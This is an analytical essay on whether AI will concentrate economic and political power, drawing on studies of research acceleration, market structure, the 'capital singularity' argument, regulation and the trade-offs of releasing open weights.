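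Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how reliable agents are at messy work, but weaker evidence that agents don't speed up research. An agent that fails half its three-hour tasks can still save a lot of time if a person can quickly tell which ones failed. Naam also notes that METR found Anthropic's models were accelerating AI progress, but that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, which makes the finding hard for others to check.

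These figures don't show whether a lead would widen, because they describe each laboratory separately and the gap depends on how much more the leader gains than its rivals. If all the leading laboratories get a similar boost, they could stay level with one another while everyone else falls behind.

### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra argue that if models learn to do any mental work that people can do, the market for models becomes, in effect, the whole economy. Economies of scale and scope favour a few large suppliers, which would then have power far beyond business, including over politics. Korinek and Vipra therefore think that preventing concentration would check this power as well as keep prices down.

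They call this scenario speculative, and it depends on how much work AI takes over. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth over a decade. If he is right, concentration among its suppliers would hardly matter. Agents have become far more capable since he made that estimate. Even so, Anthropic's annualised sales of $80 billion in October 2026 were less than 0.1 per cent of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Sales understate a supplier's importance, as the hospital example shows, but no company is yet close to controlling most mental work.

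Power could also shift well before that point. Sharp and colleagues describe how a rich organisation could use large numbers of agents to flood a public consultation with comments or run a campaign of personalised propaganda. Small groups could use agents too, for example to draft policy proposals. A campaign group that cannot afford ten lawyers might gain more from its first good agent than a large company does from its thousandth. But the side with more agents may still win when both compete for the same official's attention.

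*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that AI favours large pools of money for a more general reason. Copying information costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero. Copyright and patents used to give producers of information some protection, as did the effort needed to extract insights from what others had published. AI greatly reduces that effort. Producers can still rely on secrecy, public funding and market power, but large firms are best placed to use secrecy and market power.

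For example, a $1 million study might find a way to cut any firm's costs by 1 per cent. A firm with costs of $10 million would save $100,000 a year and one with costs of $10 billion would save $100 million. Only the large firm would pay for the study, and it could keep the result secret. A small research company could not easily sell the finding, since customers could use AI to work it out from whatever the company revealed. Each merger makes more studies worth paying for, so the paper finds no natural limit to concentration and calls the extreme case a "capital singularity".

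The argument is less convincing about how far concentration can go. Large organisations have disadvantages, such as slow decisions, and competition law can stop mergers. Cheap copying also hurts large firms when the information being copied is theirs, as laboratories that complain about distillation have found.

### What could hold concentration back

Rivalry between states makes it less likely that a single company will gain control worldwide. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so an American company that tried to use its lead for political ends would face a foreign competitor as well as its own government. But this rivalry doesn't prevent concentration within each country and may encourage it, because a government that fears a rival has more reason to bring its leading laboratories under its influence. Rivalry also becomes a weaker check if research accelerates, because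 a lag of a few months would then be a much larger gap in capability.

Regulation is another possible check on AI companies' power. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and has called for mandatory safety rules. The collective bargaining paper argues that regulation probably would not be enough, because AI companies have political influence, the law moves slowly and countries find it hard to coordinate. Safety rules can also add to fixed costs, which would leave fewer developers. And a government strong enough to control the laboratories would hold a great deal of power, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

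Open weights take power away from both companies and governments. Korinek and Vipra add the economic argument that weights, like data, are nonrival, so users benefit most when they are free. The collective bargaining paper objects that closed models may stay ahead and that a firm still needs capital to profit from an open one.

The more serious objection is that wider access reaches more people who would do harm. If one user in a million would use a strong model to attack other people's computers, a group of 1,000 security firms would have about a one in a thousand chance of including such a user, while 100 million users would include about 100. Only a company that hosts the model can find those users and ban them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if a technology ever let small groups cause mass destruction, only much stronger policing and global governance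 could contain it. He had earlier warned about a single project dominating the world, and measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse.

The strength of this objection depends on what a model can do. Openly releasing a model that drafts letters puts nobody in danger, but openly releasing one that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as the people fixing the flaws. The argument for releasing such a model to selected users first is that it gives defenders a head start. That head start lasts only until another developer releases an equally good model, which has recently taken six to seven months in cybersecurity. Restricting a capability for much longer would require developers in several countries to agree, including some that have gained influence by giving their weights away.
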